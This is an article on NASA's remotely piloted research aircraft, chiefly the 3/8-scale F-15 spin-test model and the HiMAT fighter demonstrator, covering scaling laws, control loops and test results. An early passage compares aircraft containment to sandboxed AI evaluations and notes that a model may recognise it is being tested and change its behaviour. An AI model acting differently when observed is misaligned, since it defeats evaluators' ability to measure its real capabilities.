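# Uncrewed and Remotely Piloted Research Aircraft for Dangerous Flight Tests, and What They Show about Containing Risky AI Tests

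## Why some flight tests are made without a crew, and how

A remotely piloted research vehicle, or RPRV, is an experimental aircraft that a test pilot flies from a cockpit on the ground. NASA's Flight Research Center at Edwards, California (renamed Dryden in 1976 and now called Armstrong) flew its first in December 1969. The center later used the method to test deliberate spins, wings that might come off and a fighter full of untried technology. Other test aircraft have had no pilot, even on the ground, and have followed a path that engineers programmed beforehand. Many aircraft of both kinds are subscale vehicles, which are smaller aircraft used to predict how a full-size one will behave.

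Removing the crew from a test aircraft protects them but not the people below. *Isolation* here means keeping people out of reach of a dangerous test, and *containment* means keeping the thing under test, and its effects, inside a set boundary. A pilotless glider over a desert bombing range is isolated as soon as it leaves the launch aircraft, but it is contained only while a person or device keeps it over the range.

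AI testers face a similar problem. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, they measure how much harm a model could do, often with its safety filters off. They may run the model in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, and let it act as an agent, taking many steps on its own with software tools. There is no crew to remove from a sandbox, so people are protected only as long as it contains the model. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change its behavior.

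### Spins, untried structures and hypersonic flight

In April 1971 the US Assistant Secretary of the Air Force for Research and Development sent a memorandum about stalls and spins. The country was losing aircraft to them every year, especially fighters, but he pointed out that little research was being done on them. According to NASA's *Where Are They Now*, the Flight Research Center spent that spring and summer studying whether a small remotely piloted fighter could be used for this research. In November NASA Headquarters approved flights of a 3/8-scale model of the F-15, the fighter McDonnell Douglas was then developing for the Air Force.

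Spins fit badly into the routine of ordinary flight testing, which establishes an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, angles and loads in which tests have shown it to fly safely. Gratton's *Pushing the Envelope* describes how a designer and a test pilot do this for a light aircraft. Engineers first load the wings on the ground to 1.5 times the greatest load they should meet in flight. For an ultralight with a limit of 4g, or four times the aircraft's weight, that means 6g. The designer also calculates the speed at which the wings would twist off, and sets a maximum diving speed safely below it. These limits form part of a box on a graph of load against airspeed, which the pilot explores carefully from the inside. If the aircraft starts to handle badly below the maximum speed, the pilot and designer agree on a lower maximum. The stalling speed sets the low-speed edge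 of the box. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the stalling speed grows with the square root of the load. An aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in level flight therefore stalls at 100 knots in a 4g pull-up.

Engineers call this process envelope expansion. It is fairly safe because each step is small and the pilot can back out of it, but a pilot cannot enter a spin in steps like these.

A wing's lift increases with its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle the wing stalls and loses lift. A stall may lead to a loss of control, called a departure, and a departure may lead to a spin, a sustained rotating descent. If one wing drops during a stall, it meets the air at a still steeper angle, loses more lift and drops further. Chambers (2010), in *Modeling Flight*, identifies this feedback, called wing autorotation, as what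 drives a spin. In a steady spin, the air pushes the nose down while the rotating mass along the fuselage pulls it up toward the horizontal, and the two turning effects balance. The point at which they balance largely determines the rate and angle of the spin, and recovery from some spins is impossible.

Designers can keep a transport away from these conditions, but a fighter has to operate over its whole flight envelope, as Holleman (1974) explained in *Initial Results from Flight Testing a Large, Remotely Piloted Airplane Model*. Researchers had studied spins with models for decades, floating small ones in vertical wind tunnels and dropping larger ones from helicopters. For some designs, notably those with much of their mass in the fuselage, the models had predicted the real aircraft's behavior poorly. Holleman (1976), in *Summary of Flight Tests to Determine the Spin and Controllability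 Characteristics*, added that the piloting in the older model tests was less realistic than engineers would like. A large model flown remotely by a test pilot might improve both the predictions and the piloting, and losing it would cost far less than losing a real aircraft. NASA puts the price of each of its three F-15 models at a little more than $250,000, about 4 percent of the $6.8 million for a full-size F-15.

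*Unmanned Vehicle Systems Experiences at the Dryden Flight Research Facility* (Rezek, 1983) gives two reasons for flying without a pilot aboard. The flight could be dangerous, or qualifying the vehicle to carry a person could be prohibitively expensive. Cost was the reason for Dryden's first remotely piloted research vehicle, the Hyper III. Its design, for a reentry vehicle, came out of a paper study, and nobody thought it important enough to justify a fully rated aircraft. Dryden built one from Dacron cloth over a tubular frame and dropped it from a helicopter.

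Both reasons apply to untried structures. Flutter is a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing in moments, and a test of the flutter limit may have to cross it. One of NASA's drones for aerodynamic and structural testing went past its flutter limit and lost a wing. The center collected the wreck and rebuilt the drone. Another remotely piloted research vehicle flew with a wing set at a slant across the fuselage, though some people had said it would not fly. Rezek credits that flight with giving people the confidence to build a version with a pilot on board. The same reasoning has recently revived interest in small free-flying models. Raju Kulkarni, La Rocca and colleagues recommend them for unconventional aircraft, whose behavior engineers cannot reliably predict from older designs.

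Pilots had already flown at hypersonic speeds, above about five times the speed of sound, in NASA's X-15 rocket plane, which passed Mach 6 in the 1960s. But it was impractical to put a crew on the first flights of a new kind of engine that runs only at very high speed. A rocket has to bring the engine up to that speed first, and a vehicle just big enough to run it for a few seconds has no room for a cockpit. A crewed version would have meant building a much larger aircraft, and paying to make it fit for a person, before anyone knew whether the engine worked in flight.

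### Flying from the ground

A flight of the F-15 model began when a B-52 released it from under a wing at about 13,700 meters (45,000 feet) and roughly two thirds of the speed of sound, with the model's control surfaces locked. Three seconds later the surfaces unlocked, and the pilot took over from a closed, insulated room on the ground. He had a stick, rudder pedals, ordinary round-dial instruments and a small black-and-white television picture from the model's nose. The model had no engine, so he had only a few minutes of gliding to fit in some 40 planned maneuvers.

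*Development of a Remote Digital Augmentation System* (Edwards and Deets, 1975) describes the loop that connected the pilot to the model aircraft. Sensors on board measured the aircraft's motion and the positions of its control surfaces, and a telemetry radio link sent the readings to the ground 200 times a second. The readings went to the pilot's instruments and to a minicomputer with 16K words of memory. The computer combined them with the positions of the stick and pedals using control laws, the formulas that turn a pilot's request into movements of the control surfaces. An uplink that the Navy had developed for its drones sent the resulting commands to the aircraft about 53 times a second. The computer and the encoder added a delay of 7.5 to 12.5 milliseconds. The radio signals' round trip added only about half a millisecond at a range of 75 kilometers.

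The aircraft could stay simple because the control laws ran in a computer on the ground, and the onboard equipment only had to receive commands and move the control surfaces. Engineers wrote the control laws in Fortran and could make the computer imitate the full-size F-15's control system or use a simpler one. Holleman reported that they added seven digital filters to the program between the second and third flights, a change that would have been much harder to make on board the aircraft.

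The drawback was dependence on a radio link that needed a clear line of sight. The horizon could block the signal, and so could the model's own wing in an extreme attitude. Edwards and Deets estimated a working range of about 55 kilometers with the model at an altitude of 1,500 meters and 185 kilometers with it at 13,700 meters. While the computer was stabilizing the aircraft, a gap in the signal of more than several tenths of a second was unacceptable. They nevertheless duplicated only the uplink antennas and encoders on the ground and the explosive charges that deployed the model's parachutes.

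Those parachutes were the response to nearly every failure. If the uplink was lost for half a second, an autopilot leveled the wings to give the signal time to return. A lasting loss of signal, a descent below 4,570 meters, or too high a dynamic pressure started the recovery sequence, and the pilot could also start it. Dynamic pressure is the pressure of the oncoming air, which rises with air density and the square of speed and determines the loads on the aircraft. A small drogue parachute slowed the model, a main parachute 24 meters across held it up, and a helicopter caught it in midair. On some later flights, the pilot landed it on skids instead. The system existed mostly to save the model, though it overlaps with flight termination, the deliberate ending of a flight before the vehicle can reach people.

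The pilot of the first F-15 flight was on the ground, but he still found it stressful and said "it wasn't fun". Rezek reports that the pilot's heart rate usually stayed under 80 beats a minute, even on hazardous flights in real aircraft. This time it jumped to 150 shortly after the drop and stayed near 130 for most of the flight. Rezek argues that responsibility causes a stronger physical response than fear for one's own safety. The pilot himself blamed the lack of ordinary sensations, which left him slow to settle after anything unexpected. Events also seemed to come faster than in practice, so the center began running its simulator at 1.4 times real time to prepare pilots.

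The missing sensations also deprive the pilot of some information. Holleman found that a remote pilot noticed unplanned swings in angle of attack much less readily than a pilot on board, and warned that a less forgiving aircraft would need explicit precautions. The F-15 pilot considered his ratings of the model's handling more valid than ratings from a simulator, but Chambers, drawing on NASA's longer experience, advises against using remotely piloted models to rate handling and prefers simulators. They may disagree less than it appears, since the pilot was rating simple tasks on a docile aircraft and Chambers is most concerned with precision maneuvers.

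A vehicle on a programmed path avoids much of this. An onboard autopilot makes the corrections, and a brief loss of signal need not matter. But someone must know enough about the flight to write the program. A spin test is meant to find out what the aircraft will do after control is lost, and the test team may want to change the plan, or even the control system, during the flight. A programmed path suited NASA's X-43A, which tested a new hypersonic engine. The engine was the unknown, but engineers could specify the path in advance, and the flight left little for a human pilot to do. Rezek's earlier conclusion that exploring unknown engineering territory rules out preprogrammed control altogether was therefore too sweeping.

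When NASA tested a glider at high angles of attack, the pilot on the ground could improvise, and because no life depended on the aircraft, the team could expand its flight envelope in large steps. Holleman thought a team could investigate the whole envelope in a single flight.

### What a small aircraft can predict

A small copy of an airplane pitches and rolls faster than the airplane does, for the same reason that a short pendulum swings faster than a long one. In *dynamic scaling*, engineers set a model's mass and inertia so that its motions match the full-size aircraft's after a known conversion. The conversion depends on both flying in the same gravity.

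Let N be the model's length as a fraction of the full-size length. A falling object covers a distance proportional to the square of the time, so falling N times as far takes √N times as long. Speed is distance over time, so it scales by N/√N, or √N. Angles stay the same while time shrinks, so rotation rates rise by a factor of 1/√N. Engineers express the condition as an equal Froude number, V²/lg, where V is speed, l is length and g is the acceleration of gravity.

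The model's weight must shrink in the same proportion as the force of the air on it, or the air will throw it about too much or too little. That force is proportional to air density, wing area and the square of speed. Speed squared scales as N and wing area as N², so the force scales as N³ times the ratio of the air densities. Moment of inertia, the resistance to being turned, is proportional to mass times length squared, so it scales as N⁵ times the same ratio. Chambers tabulates these rules, and the last column here gives the results for the F-15 model.

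| Quantity | Model value as a multiple of full-size value | At N = 3/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | √N | 0.61 |
| Time | √N | 0.61 |
| Rotation rate | 1/√N | 1.63 |
| Linear acceleration | 1 | 1 |
| Mass | N³ × air-density ratio | 0.053 × ratio |
| Moment of inertia | N⁵ × air-density ratio | 0.0074 × ratio |

The weight a model needs depends on the air-density ratio, which is the density of the air around the model divided by the density at the altitude it represents. In Chambers's example, a 1/9-scale model of a 55,000-pound fighter weighs 75.5 pounds if both fly at sea level. If the model flies at sea level to represent the fighter at 30,000 feet, it must weigh 201.9 pounds. With its instruments installed, the F-15 model was heavier than its designers intended, and Holleman used the same rule to correct for this. A model that is too heavy for the air it flies in moves like the real aircraft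 in thinner air, so he could assign the results to a higher altitude.

A scale model rotates faster than the full-size aircraft, so rotation rates have to be converted. The F-15's control system had a computer-assisted mode that could make a departure from controlled flight worse, so the system switched that mode off when the aircraft yawed, swinging its nose left or right, at more than 42 degrees per second. The equivalent rate at 3/8 scale is 42 × 1.63, or about 69 degrees per second, and NASA used 70. A 1/9-scale model rotates three times as fast as its original, and Chambers notes that NASA often had to split the flying of such models between two or more pilots. One person could fly the 3/8-scale model because it rotated more slowly.

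The scaling rules that match the effects of gravity don't match the Reynolds number or the Mach number. The Reynolds number compares the air's inertia with its viscosity and is proportional to speed times length. In the same air, a model's Reynolds number is therefore √N × N times the full-size value, or 0.23 times at 3/8 scale. The Mach number is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The model flies more slowly but the speed of sound stays the same, so a 3/8-scale model representing an F-15 at Mach 0.9 flies at Mach 0.55. Shock waves that form on the wing at the higher speed may be absent at the lower one.

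Engineers can match the Mach number instead, by flying the model as fast as the full-size aircraft. The Froude number is then 2.67 times too high, and correcting it would require gravity 2.67 times as strong. In ordinary gravity the model needs less lift for its speed than the full-size aircraft, so it flies at a lower angle of attack, which defeats the purpose of a spin test. Matching the Reynolds number in the same air is harder still, because the model would have to fly 2.67 times as fast as the full-size aircraft. Wolowicz, Brown and Gilbert (1979), in *Similitude requirements and scaling relationships as applied to model testing*, base the choice on the airflow, with Froude scaling where the air behaves as if incompressible and Mach scaling where compression matters.

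Spin researchers generally accept the Reynolds mismatch, though it can lead a test pilot to expect an easy recovery from a spin that the real aircraft can't escape. Chambers shows wind-tunnel measurements of a light aircraft whose wing produced a markedly higher maximum lift, and at a higher angle of attack, at full-size Reynolds numbers than at the model's. With such a wing, the model might enter a steep spin and recover easily, while the real aircraft settled into a spin at a higher angle of attack and failed to recover. Holleman accepted that his model's results would apply to the full-size aircraft only if Reynolds and Mach effects were absent. NASA made the model as large as was practical to narrow the Reynolds gap, which is about six times smaller at 3/8 scale than at 1/9, but only tests of the full-size F-15 could show whether that was enough.

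## The three-eighths-scale F-15 and its spin tests

A B-52 released the F-15 model for its first free flight on October 12, 1973, after carrying it on two flights without releasing it. By December 21 the model had flown free four times, but nobody had yet tried to spin it. The pilot made small, sharp movements of one control surface at a time, and engineers used the model's response to calculate its stability and the effect of each surface. Holleman reported 63 of these maneuvers in the four flights and usable results from 51 of them. At high angles of attack the model was more stable in roll and yaw than expected from wind-tunnel data.

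The work went quickly, and Edwards and Deets counted only 40 minutes of flying in the first nine flights. On one early flight, the pilot explored a large part of the model's range of angles of attack in the last two minutes. He pulled up to about 30° three times. Once he also applied full roll control, and the model rolled until its wings were vertical and its nose pointed at the ground, but it still responded to the controls. The spin results that Holleman published in January 1976 came from about 15 flights. NASA later flew the model as the Spin Research Vehicle, and Chambers puts the total at more than 50 flights. Engineers used it with a simulator and a smaller drop model to work out how pilots might enter spins in the F-15.

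The model cost about 4 percent as much as a full-size F-15, but that price covered only the aircraft. Each flight also needed a B-52, an escort aircraft, a recovery helicopter and a staffed ground station. According to American Spacecraft's *Aerospace Flights (1980-1986)*, a history of NASA flight research, ground support for remotely piloted flights cost nearly as much as for crewed ones, and the method was controversial. NASA's main saving was that it had less to lose in a crash.

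### Making the model spin

The F-15 was hard to spin, and the first two attempts failed. In one, the pilot pulled up to the maximum angle of attack, held full left rudder and pushed the stick to the right. The model pitched down into a fast, steep spiral, and recovery controls stopped it in one turn. The other attempt ended when the model reached its minimum altitude and the drogue parachute opened. Holleman classed both as post-stall gyrations, uncontrolled motions after a stall that never settle into a spin.

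The team then moved the model's center of gravity back to about the rear limit for the real aircraft. This made the model less stable in pitch, and the pilot could hold it at an angle of attack of about 40° instead of 32°. The model spun on many of the later attempts.

The pilots could start a spin to the left by holding left rudder and right stick, because at high angles of attack both push the F-15's nose left. The aircraft rolls partly by moving the two halves of its horizontal tail in opposite directions. Barnhart (1982), in *Analysis of Rotary Balance Data for the F-15 Airplane*, found that at angles of attack of 30° and above this movement swings the nose away from the direction of the intended roll. At the steepest angles it has little other effect.

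To recover from a left spin, the pilot moves the stick to the left, which pushes the nose back to the right. The rudder adds little because it has lost most of its effect at these angles. Since the stick pushes the nose the opposite way, an automatic system that tried to stop the roll would have driven the aircraft further into the spin. The F-15's computer-assisted control mode therefore switched itself off in a fast yaw.

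The two halves of the tail could move furthest apart when the stick was near its neutral position, but the pilot had to pull the stick fully back to reach a high angle of attack. The pilot then had to ease it forward again to get the most yaw.

In one spin that Holleman describes, the pilot rolled the model upside down and let the nose fall until it pointed straight at the ground. He then pulled from 0g to 4g in less than half a second, and the angle of attack rose to about 63°. He applied full rudder and opposite stick, and eased the stick forward. The model pitched, rolled and yawed violently before it settled at an angle of attack of about 80°. It fell almost vertically with its fuselage nearly level, turning once every 3 seconds and losing about 120 meters per turn. When the pilot moved the stick in the direction of the spin, the model recovered in four turns.

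Holleman converted all these figures to full-size values. The model itself was turning once every 1.8 seconds.

A second pilot repeated the maneuver with gentler stick movements, got almost the same spin, and recovered in about three turns. In a later spin, a pilot let the stick drift too far forward during the recovery. This restricted the tail's movement and cut the spin's deceleration from about 6 degrees per second squared to 0.9. The model took six or seven turns to recover and lost roughly 900 meters. The same mistake could have killed the pilot of a real F-15 at low altitude.

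### What the 15 attempts found

Holleman recorded 15 attempts to spin the model, at altitudes equivalent to about 9,150 to 15,500 meters for the full-size aircraft. Six produced erect (upright) spins, and five produced inverted spins. Two ended in the post-stall gyrations already described. In the other two, a device called a stall inhibiter prevented a spin.

Holleman looked among the erect spins for basic modes, his term for spins that continue with the controls in neutral, and found one clear example. The pilot selected the F-15's simpler mechanical control mode and held the rudder and stick in opposite directions, which drove the model to an angle of attack of about 80°. When he returned the controls to neutral, the rotation slowed and the model settled at about 61°, turning once every 5 seconds. It stayed there for seven turns, until he applied recovery controls.

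Holleman was less sure about the faster spin, at 80° and 3 seconds per turn. It appeared steady, but the pilots had left the controls in neutral only briefly, so he called it a possible second mode. The example that ended at 61° suggests that the fast spin may sometimes continue only while the pilot keeps applying control inputs.

NASA's Langley Research Center had tested a 13-percent-scale F-15 model with similar aims. In a comparable maneuver, it reached a yaw rate of about 110 degrees per second at 80°. With neutral controls, it settled at about 60 degrees per second and 60°. The larger model's figures were about 105 and 60 degrees per second, at almost the same angles. The larger model was nearly three times the size of the smaller one, so the close match is good evidence that scale made little difference to these spins over that range. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the engines,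 since neither model had any.

The inverted spins were less worrying. The pilot started them by flying upside down with the stick fully forward and applying full rudder, and the angle of attack reached about −70° in the most extreme case. The model lost altitude quickly, at about 250 meters per turn, but it usually recovered in less than one turn once the pilot returned the controls to neutral. At lower altitudes the motion was closer to a spiral than a spin.

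Holleman did find one problem with the F-15's control system, which could move the rudder in the wrong direction even after the pilot had taken his feet off the pedals. The system moved the rudder whenever the pilot moved the stick sideways, and the rudder's direction depended on whether the stick was forward or back, so the pilot had to center the stick as well.

The stall inhibiter was a proposed addition to the full-size F-15's control system. It began pushing the nose down at an angle of attack of 13° and pushed harder as the angle rose to 23°. It also reacted to rapid pitching. The pilot could overcome it only by pulling harder on the stick. He did so in the first test, reaching 54° and 4g with the rudder and stick in opposite directions. The model entered a diving spiral instead of a spin, and recovered as soon as he returned the controls to neutral. The second test used a slower entry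 and ended the same way.

Holleman concluded that the inhibiter had performed as designed, preventing spins even when the pilot tried to force them. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two tests, and in the first the pilot seems to have held the stick back longer than in some earlier attempts, which by itself would have reduced the yaw. The inhibiter also worked only in the computer-assisted mode. Its designers had reasoned that the aircraft was harder to spin in the mechanical mode, but the program's longest steady spin happened in that mode.

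### Matching the simulator to the flights

The test team also had a simulator, which calculated the F-15's motion from forces measured in wind tunnels. At first nobody could make the simulated aircraft spin. The team found two methods that consistently produced a spin only after persistent attempts, some rough enough to count as abuse of a real aircraft. Pilots then used the simulator to refine the maneuvers they would try in flight.

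The mechanical mode had seemed especially safe because, early in the program, normal flying on the simulator indicated that the F-15 could not be spun in that mode. But nobody had yet tried the right maneuver. Someone later found that the aircraft would spin if the pilot slowed down, rolled the wings to vertical, let the nose fall, and then applied rudder and opposite stick without moving the stick forward or back. The real model also spun when a pilot tried much the same maneuver.

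The first simulated spins looked like the ones the pilots later flew, but differed on closer inspection. To check the simulator, engineers fed it the control-surface movements recorded during a real spin. The simulated aircraft should have repeated the flight if the simulator was accurate enough, but it did not.

This was a severe test because the simulation used recorded control movements, with no pilot to correct for errors. A small error in the calculated forces puts the simulated aircraft at a slightly different angle from the real one, so the next recorded control movement is slightly wrong for it. The two motions then drift further apart every second.

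The team stopped replaying recordings and asked pilots to fly the same maneuvers in the simulator. Between flights, engineers replaced wind-tunnel values with values measured on the model. They also slightly changed the yaw damping (the air's resistance to the nose turning) at high angles of attack. The simulator then produced spins that resembled the real ones. The table compares one simulated spin with the flight the pilot was trying to reproduce.

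| Quantity | Flight | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Time per turn | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Maximum yaw rate | about 120 degrees per second | about 122 degrees per second |
| Angle of attack in the spin | 80° | 77° |
| Maximum roll rate during entry | 100 degrees per second | 67 degrees per second |
| Build-up of yaw rate during entry | 7.9 degrees per second, each second | 5.6 degrees per second, each second |

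The simulator reproduced the settled spin well, but its spin entry was too gentle and its recovery took about 15 percent longer than in flight. Engineers had adjusted the simulator to fit flight data, so its agreement with the flights does not count as independent prediction. Holleman warned that the approach might not work for aircraft that lose control more easily than the F-15.

The model's parachutes opened at about 4,600 meters, so its flights could not show what a long spin would do at lower altitudes. In the adjusted simulator, the team let the aircraft spin for five minutes, from about 12,200 meters to below 1,520. The time per turn rose only from 2.8 to 2.9 seconds. Denser air made the fast spin harder to start and easier to stop, but a spin that had already settled could continue almost to the ground.

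### The pilot's view from the ground

Before each flight the pilot spent 15 to 20 hours in the simulator, preparing for about seven minutes in the air. Even so, the flights were rushed and stressful.

One pilot's comments, which Holleman published in 1974, help explain the strain. He estimated that he gave 90 percent of his attention to a single instrument, a ball about 12.5 centimeters across that showed which way the model was pointing. He found the television picture from the model's nose distracting during the research maneuvers, though it was useful at other times.

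Without the sensations of flight, the pilot had to read everything from the instruments, one at a time, which slowed his judgment. He reported that he had been satisfied with very little evidence in the simulator but wanted much more when flying an untried aircraft. During spins, the roll-rate and yaw-rate dials also became important because they showed what kind of spin had developed and whether the recovery was working.

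A flight engineer sat with the pilot, called out the next maneuver and switched control modes for him. The pilot found this help important and unobtrusive. Holleman also thought the pilot benefited from being away from the aircraft, because he could concentrate fully on the task without being thrown about by violent motion or being in danger. That is plausible for the spins, since the pilots had rehearsed the entry and recovery many times. Slow judgment would matter more if an aircraft did something that nobody had rehearsed.

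### How the full-size F-15 compared

The model differed from the real aircraft in several ways that could have made predictions based on it less accurate. It had no engines, so it lacked thrust and the gyroscopic effect of spinning turbines. A flat plate blocked each air inlet. The model also weighed 43 percent more than the scaling rules required, and its moments of inertia were 59 to 77 percent too high. These errors differed in size, so Holleman's altitude correction could not remove them all exactly, and he used an average.

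The model's lack of thrust may have mattered most. In tests in a large wind tunnel at NASA's Ames Research Center, simulated thrust made the F-15 considerably more stable. Without thrust, it could become unstable in yaw at an angle of attack of about 35°. Holleman's model was also hardest to control at 35° to 40°, where slight control movements, or perhaps gusts, could change its stability. The unpowered model may therefore have been easier to upset than the real aircraft.

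The Air Force published its own stall and post-stall tests of the full-size F-15A in January 1976, the same month as Holleman's report. Barnhart later described a typical spin from those tests. The aircraft spun to the right at an angle of attack of 75°, turned about once every 3 seconds, and recovered in about four turns. Barnhart compared this spin with his own predictions and did not discuss the 3/8-scale model, but the full-size results can be compared with the model's.

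His predictions came from a 1/12-scale model on a rotary balance, a rig that turns a model steadily in a wind tunnel and measures the forces on it. A computer then searched for combinations of angle and rotation rate at which the turning effects would cancel out. He also cited tests of a 1/30-scale model in Langley's vertical spin tunnel.

| Test | Source | Fast spin | Slower spin | Recovery from fast spin |
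|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/8-scale model in flight | Holleman | 80°, 3 seconds per turn | 61°, 5 seconds per turn | 3 to 4 turns with correct controls |
| 13-percent-scale model in flight | Holleman | 80°, 3 seconds | 60°, 5 seconds | — |
| 1/30-scale model in spin tunnel | Barnhart | 81°, 2.4 seconds | 55° to 67°, 4.8 seconds | about 4 turns |
| Calculation from 1/12-scale model | Barnhart | 80°, 2.7 seconds | 65°, 5.1 seconds | — |
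| Full-size F-15A | Barnhart | 75°, 3 seconds | paused near 60° during recovery | about 4 turns |

Judging from the one published spin, a small sample, the 3/8-scale model predicted the fast spin well. It had the right rotation rate and about the right recovery, but its angle of attack was about 5° too high. Some of that difference may come from the full-size test, because the pilot stopped forcing the spin at about the moment it reached its fastest rate, and the spin may not have settled. The much smaller models did about as well, so NASA may have gained less for predicting spins from building such a large model than it had hoped.

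The Reynolds number had been one of the main reasons for building a large model, but it made little difference to the F-15's fast spin. When Barnhart corrected his small-scale data for it, the predicted angle of attack fell from 80° to 77° and the rotation rate stayed the same. He concluded only that low-Reynolds-number data were adequate for this particular aircraft.

The full-size tests also showed that, at angles of attack between 62° and 65°, the controls lost much of their power to stop the rotation in spins to the right but not in spins to the left. Barnhart attributed the difference to vortices, swirling streams of air that form around a long nose at steep angles. Near 60°, they can leave the nose unevenly and push it to one side. He had measured a similar sideways push on his wind-tunnel model. Holleman had not reported the difference, and would have struggled to detect it with only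 six erect spins, entered in different ways.

So a pilot still had to take a real F-15 into a spin. Holleman had expected this, and wrote that full-scale tests were needed to complete the comparison. But Edwards and Deets noted that NASA could do much of the testing with the remotely piloted model before anyone spun the full-size aircraft. By then there were predictions of how the F-15 would spin and which controls would stop the spin. American Spacecraft credits the program with providing useful information for the fighter's final revisions.

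Those predictions applied to the F-15 as it was in the 1970s. Barnhart's report was mainly about the effect of adding conformal fuel tanks, which fit closely against the sides of the fuselage. He predicted that the tanks would make spins slightly flatter and faster, and warned that the aircraft might go out of control more easily. In the spin tunnel, a model with the tanks took about six turns to recover instead of four.

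The later F-15E carried such tanks and was heavier. According to FlightGlobal, several operational F-15Es went out of control, and at least two crashed after unrecoverable spins. The Air Force limited F-15Es with the tanks to a 20° angle of attack and began a project called Keep Eagle in 1993 to fix the problem.

Crews flew the tests in full-size aircraft at Edwards from August 1994 to August 1995. *The KEEP EAGLE F-15E High Angle-of-Attack Flight Test Program* (1996) describes the work as high risk. Early on, the team applied some of the caution of ordinary envelope expansion to spin testing by increasing the yaw rate in controlled stages and measuring how well the controls could stop it. The modified F-15E was very resistant to spins, and the Air Force lifted the limit.

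## HiMAT, an experimental fighter flown from the ground

The F-15 model was a cheap glider based on a real fighter. NASA and the US Air Force tried remote piloting on a more ambitious aircraft in the Highly Maneuverable Aircraft Technology (HiMAT) program. The HiMAT aircraft was a supersonic jet representing a fighter that existed only as a design. In August 1975 Rockwell International won a contract to design that fighter and build two flying versions at 0.44 scale.

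The main goal was a sustained 8g turn at Mach 0.9 and 25,000 feet (7,620 meters). In a sustained turn, an aircraft keeps its speed and altitude. Sustaining 8g is much harder than reaching it briefly, because a hard turn creates so much drag that most aircraft slow down or descend. According to NASA's *HiMAT* (2002), an F-16 could sustain only about 4.5g at the same altitude.

Putnam and Robinson (1984), in *Closing the Design Loop on HiMAT (Highly Maneuverable Aircraft Technology)*, explain that the scale depended on which jet engines were available. With the chosen engine, a 0.44-scale aircraft would have about the same ratios of thrust to weight and weight to wing area as the full-size fighter. Wing area shrinks with the square of length, so the weight had to shrink to 0.44², or 0.19, of the fighter's. The fighter would have weighed about 7,700 kilograms, so the small version needed to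 weigh about 1,490. HiMAT weighed 1,530 at launch. The scaling rules used for the F-15 model, which reproduce an aircraft's motions, would have required only about 660 kilograms at the same altitude. HiMAT could therefore imitate the fighter's steady turns at the fighter's own speed, but it would not pitch and roll like a scaled-down fighter. The turns did not match exactly either, because the small aircraft's wings ended up a different shape from the fighter's, and the team lowered the altitude for the goal from 30,000 feet to 25,000.

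A B-52 released HiMAT at about 45,000 feet. A test pilot on the ground flew it by radio, as with the F-15 model, and landed it on skids on a dry lakebed. Free flights ran from July 27, 1979, to January 12, 1983. One vehicle made 14 flights, mainly to expand the flight envelope, and the other made 12, mainly to gather research data. Kempel and Earls (1988), in *Flight control systems development and flight test experience*, put the total flying time at about 11 hours. Landis, in *Rockwell HiMAT (Highly Maneuverable Aircraft Technology)*, gives twice that, but his average of about 30 minutes per flight fits the lower figure better.

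### The 8g turn

HiMAT had a small wing, called a canard, just ahead of its main wing. Rockwell built both from layers of carbon fiber set in epoxy. It angled the fibers so that the surfaces would twist as they bent, a technique called aeroelastic tailoring. In a hard turn, the front edge of the wingtip would twist downward, which spread the lift efficiently along the wing. In level flight, the wing would return to a shape with less drag.

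The designers also planned to put the center of gravity unusually far back. When it is well forward, an aircraft is statically stable, meaning its nose tends to return after a disturbance. This tendency weakens as the center of gravity moves back, and eventually reverses. A less stable aircraft can turn with less drag, but a computer must keep correcting it. With HiMAT's center of gravity in the planned position, a small disturbance during the landing approach would have doubled in 0.45 seconds without the computer's corrections.

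HiMAT never flew with the instability it was designed for. The team first added lead ballast to make the aircraft stable, then removed some of it as they learned how the aircraft behaved (Deets, DeAngelis and Lux, 1986, *HiMAT Flight Program*). They stopped at roughly neutral stability, with the center of gravity still about 5 percent of the wing's average front-to-back width ahead of the designed position. Going further would have meant checking another set of control laws, which would have taken resources from other experiments.

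Whether HiMAT met its main goal therefore depends on whether flying at 8g was enough or the aircraft had to sustain 8g as designed. Test pilot Bill Dana first demonstrated an 8g maneuver on February 3, 1982, and Kempel and Earls treat the goal as achieved. Deets and colleagues are more careful. They compared the turns that the aircraft could sustain with its center of gravity in several positions. With the center of gravity as far back as they flew it, the result matched the prediction for that position. From the trend, they had "strong confidence" that the aircraft could have exceeded 8g in the designed position. That is an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one, because it extends a measured trend only a short distance.

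HiMAT's supersonic goal was to hold a 3g turn for 3.5 minutes at Mach 1.4 and 40,000 feet. It managed 4g, but the team had to end the turn early and calculated from the fuel consumption how long it could have continued.

### The tests that engineers skipped

With no crew to protect, NASA and Rockwell could take more risks and start flying sooner. They relied on new computer programs for much of the design and did little wind-tunnel testing. They also skipped laboratory tests of the wing material and flutter tests with a model.

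Skipping the materials tests probably caused an error in the wing design. To get as much twist as possible, Rockwell had arranged the fibers in an unusual pattern whose properties nobody had measured. When engineers loaded the finished wing and canard on the ground, both twisted about 20 percent less than predicted, and measurements in flight matched the ground results. Samples of the material were tested only afterward. Deets and colleagues concluded that wrong assumptions about its properties were the most likely cause of the error.

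The missing twist reduced the turn by only about 0.05g, so the error mattered little. But the same analysis indicated that a wing with an ordinary fiber pattern would have twisted nearly as much, so the unusual pattern had made the wing harder to build without warping for almost no gain in performance.

Flutter was a more serious risk. On the second and third flights, sensors showed that vibrations in the canard were dying away too slowly. The trend suggested the canard might flutter at about Mach 0.95. Putnam and Robinson report that the control surfaces were loose because the bolts in their linkages were well below the specified tightness. After technicians tightened the bolts, the damping rose by 300 to 400 percent. The team caught the problem by measuring the vibrations in flight before going faster. A flutter test with a scale model might well have missed it, because the fault was in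 the assembly of the real aircraft.

The lack of wind-tunnel data caused the most work. Evans and Schilling (1984), in *The Role of Simulation in the Development and Flight Test*, describe two early sets of predictions about how the air would push on HiMAT, the first mostly from calculation and the second from a minimal wind-tunnel test. The two sets differed greatly, and the project's managers trusted them so little that they decided to fly the aircraft in a stable condition first.

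The flights confirmed their doubts. HiMAT was more stable in pitch than predicted but less stable in yaw, where the designers had already expected unusually little stability. The control laws for roll and yaw could not compensate for the difference, and engineers had to redesign them using flight measurements. This problem was separate from the error in the wing's twist, since the wing's flexibility had no significant effect on stability.

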